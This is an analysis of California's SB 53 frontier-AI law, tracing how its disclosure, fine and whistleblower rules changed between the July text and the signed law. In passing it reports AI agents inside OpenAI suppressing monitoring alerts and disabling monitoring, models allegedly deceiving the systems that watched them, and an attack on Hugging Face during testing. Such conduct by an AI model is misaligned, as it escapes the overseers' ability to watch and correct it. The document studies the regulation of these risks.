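- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

None of these items is a risk assessment. A reader could learn that a start-up's model writes in twelve languages without learning whether anyone had tested it for dangerous abilities. (Large frontier developers publish the same seven items in addition to their summaries.)

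### Models used only inside the company

A report published at release comes too late for some of the most serious risks. A company may use a new model for months before selling it, often with more computing power and fewer safeguards than customers will get. The Working Group warned that capable systems might learn to deceive people and evade oversight, and it wanted oversight to cover internal testing as well as released products. Singer and colleagues add that AI could fully automate AI research, with each generation of models building the next. This automation would happen first inside the companies that develop the models.

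The July text required large developers to publish any assessment of catastrophic risk or dangerous capabilities arising from internal use. It let them choose their own schedule but required them to state it in days in the published protocol, so anyone could have noticed when an assessment was late.

The signed law requires a large frontier developer to send OES "a summary of any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer must do this every three months unless it informs OES in writing of another reasonable schedule. This timing rule is firmer than the one in the July text, which had no default and did not require the schedule to be reasonable.

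The summaries are confidential. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI policy documents, OES must restrict them to staff with "a specific need to know", and they are exempt from the public records law. The act expressly allows OES to pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it gives no such permission for these summaries. The annual OES report doesn't have to cover them, even in anonymised form.

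As a result, the public can't check whether a company assessed an internal model, when it did so, or what it concluded. No one outside OES can compare the company's assessment of a model during internal use with what it wrote at release, or with what the model later did.

State attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI in August that the test behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI described as "even more capable". No release report could have covered the unreleased model. On the default schedule, OES should have received two rounds of summaries from OpenAI before the attack began on 9 July, if the company had done any assessments to summarise. It is not publicly known whether the summaries mentioned the unreleased model, or the risks of testing it without its usual safety filters.

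Publication might not have helped much in this case, because the prototype may have been too new for an assessment and OpenAI could have redacted sensitive passages. But after the attack, outsiders could at least have read what the company had believed about its test environments and judged whether other developers were making the same assumptions.

There is also a reasonable case for confidentiality, since a company may write more frankly about an unreleased model if competitors and journalists will not see the result. The case would be stronger if OES received the full assessments, but it receives summaries. The public therefore lost access without the state gaining the detail that confidentiality might have encouraged.

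### Redactions and honest mistakes

The redaction rule barely changed. In both versions, a developer may remove material from its published documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full text for five years.

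No official approves redactions in advance. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 gives the Attorney General no specific right to see the unredacted text, though an investigator could still try to obtain it by subpoena.

Redactions also matter less now that the documents are shorter. A company that redacts a test result from a full report has to show and explain the redaction, but it can leave the same result out of a summary without telling readers or giving a reason. The September text kept the July text's redaction rule but removed much of the detail that companies might have had to redact.

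Both texts also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their own safety document. The September text exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

The exemption requires a statement to be both made in good faith and reasonable. Suppose a company announces that its model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, and it later turns out that a software fault had ruined the tests. If competent staff had run the tests carefully, the statement is probably exempt. If an engineer had warned managers about the fault and been ignored, the company could hardly call its statement reasonable, even if the managers sincerely believed it.

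This is a modest concession. Under the July wording, a developer could have broken the law by making an honest mistake despite being careful, which might have discouraged companies from saying more about risk than the law required. The signed law still covers ordinary carelessness, although the trade associations had wanted the ban to cover only intentional statements, or at most intentional and reckless ones.

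The exemption covers only statements. A company that breaks its own framework can use the exemption to defend having told the public that it was complying, but not to excuse the breach, even if it sincerely misread the document.

### The security argument

CalChamber and its allies argued in July that detailed disclosure would help attackers. They compared publishing a developer's cybersecurity practices to a bank putting "a blueprint of the location of its security cameras" online. Chamber of Progress added that malicious users could exploit the weaknesses described in release reports. The trade associations also objected that a detailed protocol could tie a developer to old methods after better ones became available.

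The argument is convincing on cybersecurity. A general description of how a developer protects its unreleased model weights is safer than a detailed one, which would give thieves information they could use. The July text allowed companies to redact such details, but they would have had to get every redaction right, and they could not have undone a mistake after publication.

The security argument is much weaker against publishing the other details. A hacker gains little from knowing whether a developer can shut down its own models, or how long an outside tester had access to a model. The argument applies partly to the results of dangerous-capability tests, since a report can give a score without printing the questions or the model's answers.

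The trade associations cited the Working Group, which had advised care with "specific details about concrete vulnerabilities". But in the same passage, the group said developers could publish general details about risks without undermining security. Elsewhere, it called transparency about tests before release "vital", in a passage that the Secure AI Project quoted to the committee. The group's advice supports withholding instructions for an attack, but does not obviously support withholding the reasons for releasing a model.

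A developer could have replaced outdated methods in its protocol whenever it found better ones, as long as it published the new version and explained the change.

In September the trade associations welcomed the reduced level of detail but objected to the confidential summaries. They called quarterly reports unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal them from OES. An office that holds risk summaries from every large frontier developer is an attractive target. But the associations also quoted, again, the Working Group's advice to notify those who could fix a vulnerability before any "broader disclosure", and a private summary to a state office is not broad disclosure.

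### What companies have published in 2026

Shortly before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, Anthropic published a framework written for the law, separate from its existing Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI also kept its older Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

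At least some release reports give reasons for their conclusions. In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in early 2026, OpenAI treated a model as having "High" cybersecurity capability at launch for the first time. It explained that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached this threshold but could not rule it out. This is close to what the July text would have required, but it doesn't establish that other companies also give their reasons.

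The same release led the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, to publicly accuse OpenAI of breaking the law. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework required special safeguards for a model with a "High" rating, to prevent it from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI called this interpretation wrong but conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said it had tried to clarify what it meant in the safety report released with the model.

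The July text would have required auditors, starting in 2030, to report promises too unclear to check. Without those auditors, a company with an ambiguous framework can offer its own interpretation after the fact, and only a court can decide whether that interpretation is right.

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three breaches during the year. This time the wording at issue was more specific. The Frontier Governance Framework says that OpenAI will assess each new model and place it in one of three tiers for each of four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini found no such tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

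OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework rather than the newer document, which it described as an explanation of how its practices align with regulatory requirements. It rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level.

That answer is fairly good on cybersecurity, where a reader can find a published rating even if it uses a different scale. It is weaker on loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that risk, according to the Midas Project. If OpenAI did not assess the models for loss of control, it seems to have broken its framework. If it did, the law required a summary of the assessment and its results in the release report. OpenAI might escape this dilemma if the framework's full wording allows another kind of assessment to count, or if the models were below 10^26 operations.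 (The Midas Project is not a neutral observer, since it was a registered supporter of SB 53.)

There is no known ruling on either accusation. At the end of September, the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) said the state was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws and investigating the Hugging Face attack. Bonta sued OpenAI on 15 November. According to the office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the suit alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that the suit accuses OpenAI of making deceptive statements about safety. California had laws against public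 nuisances and deceptive business practices long before SB 53, so the court could decide the case without settling what a published framework obliges a company to do.

The accusations against OpenAI partly confirm a criticism made before the law took effect. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Both 2026 accusations came from a nonprofit comparing public documents. This method can show that a company didn't publish something it had promised to publish, but it reveals little about whether the company ran its tests properly.

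It also works best against companies that make precise promises. The Midas Project had something specific to look for in OpenAI's three tiers, but would have had almost nothing if the framework had promised only to "consider" each risk. The July requirement for specific detail would have made such a framework harder to defend.

Outside assessments of the law's disclosure rules have been mixed. In January 2026, Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rated its transparency "partial", finding the volume of disclosure strong but nothing in the law to ensure that readers understand what companies publish. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and in November they still listed how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices California faces. The law gives no agency express power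 to set a minimum level of detail. Unless the Legislature sets one, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that a particular framework is too vague to count as a description of the company's approach.

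## Fines

SB 53 would allow a fine of up to $1 million per violation if the Attorney General persuaded a court that a company's framework was too vague or that the company had broken it. The maximum fell only for repeated breaches that the company knew about and that put people in danger, although the privacy committee's staff summarised the change as a cut from $10 million. For less serious breaches, the September amendments raised the maximum.

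### From four tiers to one ceiling

Wiener's text of 8 July had two blanks where the amounts should have been, one for ordinary violations and one for "willful or reckless" ones. The July amendments replaced them with a scale, printed in the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A developer's maximum fine depended on whether it knew about the violation and whether the violation created a material risk of death, serious physical injury or catastrophe:

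- up to $10,000 for an unknowing violation that created no such risk
- up to $100,000 for a knowing violation that created no such risk, or an unknowing one that did
- up to $1 million for a first knowing violation that created such a risk
- up to $10 million for each later violation of that kind

A developer whose first violation fell into the lowest tier paid no fine if it corrected the violation within 30 days of being notified by the Attorney General. If the violation was a missing or late document, the developer only had to publish or submit the document.

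The September text dropped the tiers and this "right to cure". Under the final text from the California Legislature, the amount depends on "the severity of the violation" and cannot exceed $1 million. The act includes no method for measuring severity and no rule on whether a repeated breach is more severe than a first one.

| Case | Maximum in the July committee text | Maximum in the signed law | Change |
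|---|---|---|---|
| First late report, unintended and harmless | Nothing if cured within 30 days of notice, otherwise $10,000 | $1 million | At least 100 times higher |
| Knowing but harmless breach | $100,000 | $1 million | 10 times higher |
| First knowing, dangerous breach | $1 million | $1 million | None |
| Repeated knowing, dangerous breach | $10 million | $1 million | 10 times lower |

The maximum also rose tenfold, from $100,000 to $1 million, for a dangerous breach that the developer did not know about.

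The difference grows when a company breaks the law several times. Suppose a developer knowingly releases four models without the safety tests it promised, and each release creates a material risk of catastrophe. Its maximum fine would have been $31 million under the July text and is $4 million under the signed law. If another developer publishes ten reports late because of poor record-keeping, and nobody is in danger, its maximum fine is $10 million under the signed law. Under the July text, it would have owed at most $90,000, provided it cured the first breach.

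A court would be very unlikely to impose close to $10 million for ten late reports, because the fine has to reflect severity. The increases in the table therefore overstate what a careless company would pay. The reduction in the maximum fine for a single violation is more certain, because no court can exceed $1 million, however severe the violation.

The staff's summary is correct because it compares the highest fine in each text. It misleads only if readers conclude that fines in general fell tenfold.

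The signed law is also easier to enforce in one respect, because the Attorney General can obtain more than $100,000 without proving that the company knew about the violation. The July text required that proof, which usually takes internal messages or a witness.

The Midas Project's September 2026 accusations against OpenAI, reported by Forlini, show how the July text and the signed law differ. If a court found that OpenAI had misread its own framework and that the missing risk assessments endangered nobody, the July text would have limited the fine to $10,000. OpenAI might have avoided even that by publishing the assessments within 30 days. The signed law allows a fine of up to $1 million for each breach.

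Newsom's 2024 veto message said that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". The September text made it easier to win a case against a careless company and raised the possible fine, but it removed the extra penalty for a company that knowingly and repeatedly endangers people.

### The paperwork complaint

CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in September that SB 53 "imposes a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error". They again requested a right to cure of at least 60 days, and asked the state to focus on material failures to comply.

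The associations overstated the penalty, since $1 million is the maximum and a minor error should cost much less. But they were right that the text set no lower maximum for technical mistakes and gave companies no chance to correct them before being fined. The July text had included both protections, so the September terms were worse for the industry on small breaches.

A right to cure makes sense when a company forgets to publish a document, because the public still gets the document and the state avoids a lawsuit, but it works less well when timing matters. Under the July text, a company could have released a model on 1 March without the required report, received a notice on 1 May and avoided a fine by publishing the report on 30 May, if the lapse was its first and was unintended and harmless. By then, customers would have used the model for three months without the report. A 60-day cure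 period might have extended that to four months.

Some breaches can't be cured. For example, testing a model after its release does not undo the release. The July text dealt with this by granting the right to cure only for first violations that were unknowing and harmless. The associations' letter proposed no such limits.

The Attorney General can still warn a company informally before suing. What companies lost in September was the legal right to a warning.

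### What counts as one violation

SB 53 sets its ceiling "per violation" but never defines a violation. In some cases this could matter more than the $1 million figure.

If the risk ratings missing for three OpenAI models were breaches, a court could count three violations (one for each model) or twelve (one for each of the four ratings promised per model), for a maximum fine of $3 million or $12 million. A company that promised to check its monitoring system weekly and skipped the checks for a year might have committed one violation or 52. The act doesn't say that a document 90 days late counts as 90 violations, and a court might hesitate to read it that way.

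The Attorney General could argue for counting many violations by citing the act's instruction to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. A company could reply that the Legislature tied the fine to severity, and that dividing a lapse into 52 violations does not make it more severe. Both arguments are reasonable. Because the act covers so few companies, a court could take years to decide between them.

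In the July text, it was also unclear whether the $10 million tier required an earlier court judgment or only an earlier breach, and more money was at stake. If an earlier breach was enough, a company facing its first lawsuit could have owed $1 million for one knowing, dangerous violation and $10 million for the next.

### What $1 million means to a large developer

The smallest companies that SB 53 can fine have $500 million in annual revenue. For a company that size, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, or about 17 hours' worth. A company with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than two hours.

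The July text applied to companies with annual revenue above $100 million, so its top fine could have reached nearly 10 percent of a covered company's annual revenue. The Assembly raised the revenue threshold fivefold in August and cut the top fine tenfold in September, which together lowered that maximum share to 0.2 percent for a single violation.

A fine of this size will not deter a company that cares only about money. If a new model would add 20 percent to the sales of a company with $5 billion in revenue, each week on the market is worth about $19 million in sales. Skipping a promised week of safety testing would therefore gain the company far more than one fine could cost it. The July text's $10 million would not have deterred it either, so the cut weakened deterrence less than one might expect from the amounts.

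The maximum fine for one violation isn't a large sum for the state either. The Department of Justice had expected to spend about $2 million a year, twice that amount, carrying out the July text.

A lawsuit's other consequences would probably deter companies more than the fine. Whatever the size of the fine, the company would have to hand over internal documents, and a ruling that it broke its own safety framework could alarm customers and investors and help other people suing it. In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic welcomed that companies would be publicly accountable for their frameworks "or face monetary penalties", but did not discuss the amount.

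### Who can be fined, and for what

The July text allowed a fine for any violation of its transparency rules by a large developer. The signed law lists the breaches that can lead to one. A large frontier developer can be fined if it:

- fails to publish or send a required document that complies with the law
- makes a false or misleading statement that the good-faith exception does not excuse
- fails to report a critical safety incident
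- fails to comply with its own framework

The list covers most of what matters but has gaps. Destroying the unredacted text of a published document before the required five years are up would violate the act, yet it does not clearly fit any item on the list. The same is true of skipping the yearly review of the framework, unless the developer commits to one in the framework.

The bigger gap is that this penalty in SB 53 never applies to frontier developers with $500 million or less in revenue. If a developer with $300 million in revenue lost control of a model, learned that someone had died as a result and told nobody, it would break the incident-reporting rule, but the Attorney General could not seek a fine under that rule. The July text would have allowed a fine.

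Summaries of the law often omit this limit. The act's official digest mentions "a civil penalty for noncompliance" without saying who pays it, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes penalties for violations in similarly general terms. Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers* does specify that the fines apply to large frontier developers and only for particular failures.

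SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws, so the Attorney General could try to use California's general rules on business conduct against a smaller developer. The Attorney General would have to build that case without the simple penalty that SB 53 sets for larger developers.

Only the Attorney General can sue for these fines, as in both July texts. City attorneys cannot, and a watchdog such as the Midas Project can only publish its accusations and hope the state acts.

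### SB 1047 and New York

| Bill | First violation | Later violations |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | 10% of the model's computing cost | 30% of the model's computing cost |
| SB 53, July committee text | $10,000 to $1 million, by tier | Up to $10 million in the top tier |
| SB 53 as signed | $1 million | $1 million |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | $10 million | $30 million |
| RAISE Act as finally agreed | $1 million | $3 million |

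SB 1047's maximum fines rose with the cost of the computing used to train a model. If that computing cost $500 million, the maximum was $50 million for a first offence and $150 million for a repeat. For the cheapest models the bill covered, at just over $100 million, the maximum for a first offence was about $10 million, the same as the highest tier in the July 2025 text. SB 53's ceiling is flat, so it matters less to companies as they spend more on training.

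SB 1047's percentage fines required actual harm or imminent danger, so a late document would not have triggered them. Under SB 53, a late document can bring a fine of up to $1 million. However, according to Ifrah Law, SB 1047 let the Attorney General sue over a violation of any provision, and the committee's analyses add that the Attorney General could have sought court orders and punitive damages. SB 53's transparency rules provide only for fines. The July 2025 text had the same limit, so the other remedies were lost between the two bills, not in the September negotiations.

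New York later lowered its maximum fines too. After SB 53 became law, the Future of Privacy Forum asked whether New York would amend the RAISE Act to match it more closely. When Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she had agreed with legislative leaders to reduce the maximum fines for first and repeat violations tenfold. New York's maximum for a first violation is now the same as California's, but New York kept a higher maximum for repeat violations, while California had removed its own three months earlier.

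### Enforcement by December 2026

The state is not known to have fined a company under SB 53, or sued for a fine, in the law's first eleven months.

Bonta's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older law. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he calls risky, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and said it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

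SB 53's penalty section provides neither remedy Boone described. Fines for the hack itself would also have been hard to obtain, because state officials had concluded that the incident was not reportable. Even if a court disagreed, failing to report one incident would cost OpenAI at most $1 million.

Some of the allegations could still support an SB 53 case later. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's models tried to deceive the systems monitoring them. According to Boone, it also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If Bonta can prove that this conduct met the law's test for reportable deception, and that OpenAI did not report it to OES on time, he would have grounds for a fine. The court would then have to decide how many violations there were.

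## Whistleblower protection for contractors and employees

Evidence that a developer hid an incident or broke its own framework will often have to come from people who work for it. SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing some of those people when they report a problem to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to deal with it. After the September amendments, the bill protected fewer people and set a higher standard for what they may report.

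### Who lost protection

The July text, as printed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, defined an employee as anyone "who performs services for an employer". It expressly included contractors, freelancers, agency workers, unpaid advisers and board members if they were involved in assessing, managing or addressing catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, the definition covered ordinary staff even if they had no such role.

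A separate clause covered outside firms that worked on catastrophic risk for a developer. The developer could not use a contract to stop such a firm or its staff from reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act to the authorities. The clause did not ban retaliation, so a developer could apparently have dropped an evaluation firm for making such a report.

The September text deleted that clause and protected only a "covered employee". The California Legislature defined this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members lost their protection, as did the outside testers and auditors whom the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection singled out in its September analysis. (The trade associations had objected in July to classing contractors as employees.)

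Many ordinary staff lost protection too, though how many depends on what "responsible" means. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, sets out a broad reading that could include anyone who works on information security, and a narrow one limited to the safety team or even part of it. The text gives the broad reading some support. Under the whistleblower provisions, unauthorised access to model weights counts as a critical safety incident if it causes property loss, whereas the rules on what companies must report require death or injury. An engineer who guards the weights is therefore arguably responsible for addressing the risk of a critical safety incident. A court may have to settle the question, and until then employees can't be sure they are protected when they contact the Attorney General.

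In one respect the September text protects more people, because it forbids retaliation by any frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

### What they may report

Under the July text, an employee needed reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities "pose a catastrophic risk". The signed law requires reasonable cause to believe that such a risk creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety.

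The word "specific" probably excludes a general worry that a company is moving too fast. The reference to public health or safety may also exclude purely financial harm. For example, the risk that a model acting alone will steal $2 billion counts as a catastrophic risk, but an employee who reported it might have to explain how the theft would endanger public health or safety.

At the September rehearing, Bauer-Kahan described the whistleblower protections using the new standard and said she believed they had been in the bill since the beginning, according to the CalMatters transcript. The bill had protected whistleblowers since February, but the July text that her committee printed does not contain this standard.

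New York's general whistleblower law also protects reports of substantial and specific dangers, but according to LawAI it covers significant harm to even one person. California's SB 53 uses a similar phrase but ties it to a much higher threshold for catastrophic risk. LawAI points out that a danger an employee expects to cause 49 deaths would not meet that threshold.

The September exclusions from catastrophic risk also limit what employees can report. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) objects in particular to the exclusion of lawful federal activity, citing the atomic bomb tests in Nevada, which were lawful but killed people and damaged the health of others.

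Both texts also protect reports that a developer has broken the act's transparency rules. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer breaks the law if it departs from its published framework, so an employee can report the departure as a violation without having to show that it could cause a catastrophe.

### Two cases

People whom SB 53 leaves out may still be protected by section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law. It protects employees in any industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law to a government agency, or to someone at work with authority over them or the problem. It does not cover contractors or reports of dangers that are legal.

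Suppose a developer hires a freelance virologist to test a new model. She finds that it can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, and the developer decides to release it anyway. Under the July text, she would have counted as an employee because she was hired to assess catastrophic risk. She could have told the Attorney General, and the developer could not have used a confidentiality agreement to stop her or ended her contract for doing so.

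The signed law does not protect a contractor who reports a dangerous capability. Section 1102.5 doesn't either, because the contractor is not an employee and a dangerous capability is not in itself a violation. If the developer published a false claim that the model was harmless, it would break the law, but the contractor would still be unprotected because she is not an employee. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that they are legally an employee. A freelancer hired for a few weeks of testing would have a much weaker case.

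She could still use the state's public channel for reporting critical safety incidents. But a capability that has not yet harmed anyone is unlikely to qualify as an incident, and SB 53 would not stop the developer from dropping her for making the report.

Suppose an engineer who maintains the same company's servers reads in its report on the model that an outside group tested the final version for catastrophic risks. He knows from the server logs that the group had access only to a much weaker early version. The July text would have protected him if he reported the false statement.

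Under the signed law, the engineer is probably not a covered employee. But SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so section 1102.5 protects him if he reports the company's false statement to the Attorney General. SB 53 expressly preserves that right for employees who are not covered. The company might reply that it made the statement reasonably and in good faith, which would make it lawful. Even then, the engineer should be protected if he had reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law.

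He would have much less protection if he had found a danger rather than a false statement. Suppose he saw in the logs that a model had repeatedly tried to disable its monitoring, and his managers ignored this without violating the company's framework or any reporting rule. The July text would have protected him for reporting it if he had reasonable cause to believe there was a catastrophic risk. The signed law would protect only a covered employee who reported it.

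| Who reports what | July committee text | SB 53 as signed | Section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance tester, a dangerous capability | Yes | No | No |
| Engineer outside the safety team, a false published statement | Yes | No | Yes |
| Engineer outside the safety team, a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Yes | No | No |
| Safety team member, the same danger | Yes | Yes, if "specific and substantial" | No |

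The September amendments therefore removed all the protection the bill would have given contractors. Ordinary staff lost much less, because they can still report violations, including violations of the many new duties the act places on companies.

### What survived

The enacted text keeps the July bill's main remedies almost word for word, with "covered employee" in place of "employee":

- **An anonymous internal channel.** A large frontier developer must let covered employees report anonymously and must update them every month on its investigation. Officers and directors must see the reports and responses every quarter, except any officer or director whom a report accuses.
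- **Legal fees.** A court may order the developer to pay the reasonable legal fees of an employee who wins.
- **The burden of proof.** The employee must show that reporting was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway.
- **Injunctions.** An employee can ask a court for a quick temporary order, and the court must consider whether other employees would otherwise be afraid to speak. The order stays in force during an appeal.

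The burden of proof could matter most in practice. If a company dismisses a safety researcher a month after she reports it and calls the dismissal a restructuring, she has to show that her report contributed to the decision, but not that the restructuring was a sham. The company then has to meet a higher standard of proof than she did.

According to LawAI, employees who report violations under the general law can also rely on this rule and seek injunctions. It is less clear whether companies must let them use the anonymous channel. If only covered employees can use it, a company could more easily identify who made a report, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to do so.

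Some weaknesses were already in the July text, so they were not September concessions. Employees need only good faith to use the internal channel, but they need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Neither text protects someone who goes to the press. Luskin notes that SB 53 does not spell out back pay or compensatory damages, though it preserves remedies under other laws. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is a small amount for a large developer.

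### The Public Press investigation

In December 2025, the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, published an investigation into how these protections had shrunk. It compared the bill's 2 September and 5 September texts and found that dozens of lines had changed in ways that restricted access to whistleblower protection. This comparison is better evidence of when the protections shrank than the floor analysis of the 2 September text.

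The outlet also asked for legislative records that might reveal who had influenced the bill. The Senate Rules Committee released only letters that dozens of organisations and companies had sent to other committees. It disclosed no direct communications with Wiener or his staff, citing an exemption that permits, but does not require, the Legislature to withhold such records. In the letters, opponents strongly objected to the early whistleblower rules, but the letters do not establish who wrote the new wording or whose objection Wiener accepted.

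Shortly after the bill passed, the Public Press asked Wiener why the late amendments had been made, and he said he could not recall details from the rush at the end of the session. The outlet then asked for the names of those involved, and a spokesperson replied that the office was "unable to answer these questions". His staff did acknowledge that he had held discussions with the trade group TechNet and that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance", but neither statement links either organization to the whistleblower changes.

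At a press event on 10 November, the Public Press asked Wiener whether the law protected employees who raised safety concerns before any harm occurred. He answered, "I think it would be before or after." The outlet disputed this, reporting that employees could usually report a safety problem only after someone had been hurt, unless the problem threatened a catastrophe.

Wiener's answer was closer to the law. The whistleblower rules use the list of critical safety incidents, most of which require actual harm, to define which employees are covered, but the Public Press read it as a list of what employees may report. Covered employees may report a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk before it has harmed anyone, or a violation of the act even if it involves no harm.

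Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, told the outlet that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. This overstates the problem, because the law requires reasonable cause, not proof. But LawAI, which reads the law as protecting early warnings, also fears that the high threshold will discourage people from speaking up, because the harm from a new kind of risk is hard to estimate.

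Sunny Gandhi, vice president of political affairs at Encode, a sponsor of the bill, said companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. He thought protecting too many people would increase the number who might use the law unfairly against their employers. Encode had tried to balance public safety against the companies' concerns about trade secrets and about whistleblowers dragging them through disputes "in public or in private".

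The bill's limits on disclosure weaken the trade-secret argument. Even the July text protected contractors only when they reported to the authorities or within the company, so it would not have protected one who leaked a secret to a journalist or a rival. The bill also exempted the state's copies of whistleblower reports from the public records law. Gandhi's other concern is stronger, since a mistaken report could still start a costly investigation, but the reasonable-cause requirement already gave companies some protection against that.

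Wiener defended the result as "a very bold new step" because, unlike section 1102.5, it protects reports about safety practices that may not violate any law. However, the Public Press found that federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railways already protect workers, including contractors, who report hazards that break no law. The Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers and had supported an early draft, told the outlet that the narrowing was "concerning".

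At the November event, Wiener said he had no plans to update SB 53. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised annual information about whistleblower reports, which should give a first indication of how much employees use the law. The requirement applies only to reports from covered employees, so a report like the server engineer's might not be included.

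## Who asked for each change

Most of the bargaining over SB 53 took place in private. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported in early September 2025 that companies were mostly raising their complaints in Wiener's office. The public evidence consists of letters from trade associations, a few remarks at a hearing and some statements to reporters.

An attribution counts here as documented if someone requested a change in writing and the text then changed to match. It is probable if testimony or a broader complaint suggests who wanted the change but no specific request is public. Otherwise it is unknown. Even a documented request does not prove that it caused the change, because several people may have wanted the same thing and Wiener may have had his own reasons for agreeing.

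It is clearest who asked for a July change that made the bill stricter. Bauer-Kahan told Wiener at a committee hearing that setting the threshold for catastrophic risk at 100 casualties "seems like a lot", according to the San Francisco Public Press, and her committee's July amendments lowered it to 50. (The outlet dates the reduction to 5 September, but it already appears in the committee's July analysis.) None of the August and September changes followed such an open exchange.

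### What the negotiators said

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the most direct official explanation for the changes when it said the bill had narrowed "to address opposition concerns". That remark covers thirteen changes and does not link any of them to a particular opponent.

At the rehearing, Wiener and Billen of Encode both said the governor's administration was among those involved in the floor amendments. According to the CalMatters transcript, Billen said the changes answered "good faith concerns about large developers", added duties for small developers and brought the bill closer to the Working Group's advice. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, gave the San Francisco Public Press a longer list of participants: the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics.

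Talks with industry had begun before the August cuts. On 12 August, the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group that opposed the bill, acknowledged "meaningful engagement with industry". Two days before the Appropriations Committee voted, Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported that Wiener was negotiating with opponents in the technology industry and trying to persuade Newsom to sign.

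These accounts agree on who took part, but none connects a participant to a particular provision. Wiener and Billen also had a reason to mention the administration, since legislators would be more willing to vote for a bill the governor seemed likely to sign.

### What the trade associations asked for

CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA sent their main list of requests, which they called their "initial views", on 12 July, four days after Wiener added the transparency rules and four days before the privacy committee amended them. In a September letter, they thanked Wiener for recent improvements and set out what they still wanted. Wiener did not amend the bill again after 5 September, so that letter could not have prompted any of the changes, but it shows which ones the associations welcomed.

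| Request | Letter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No unchecked power for the Attorney General to redefine who is covered | July | Met |
| Unified definitions, without "scheme, or course of conduct" | July | Met |
| Exclusions for public information, federal operations and immaterial contributions | July | Met |
| Exclusions for blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats | July | Refused, though assisting a human-led cyberattack no longer counts |
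| Less detail in safety protocols | July | Met |
| High-level summaries in model cards | July | Mostly met |
| Contractors out of the definition of "employee" | July | Met, and exceeded |
| Ban on false statements limited to intentional or reckless ones | July | Partly met, through the good-faith exemption |
| Flexible deadline for incident reports | Both | Refused, but developers may amend reports |
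| No responsibility for models that others have modified | Both | Refused |
| Broader right to withhold confidential information | Both | Refused |
| 60 days to cure a violation | Both | Refused |
| Enforcement only for material failures | Both | Refused |
| Coverage based on a model's risk, not a developer's size | Both | Refused |
| No separate whistleblower rules for AI | September | Refused |

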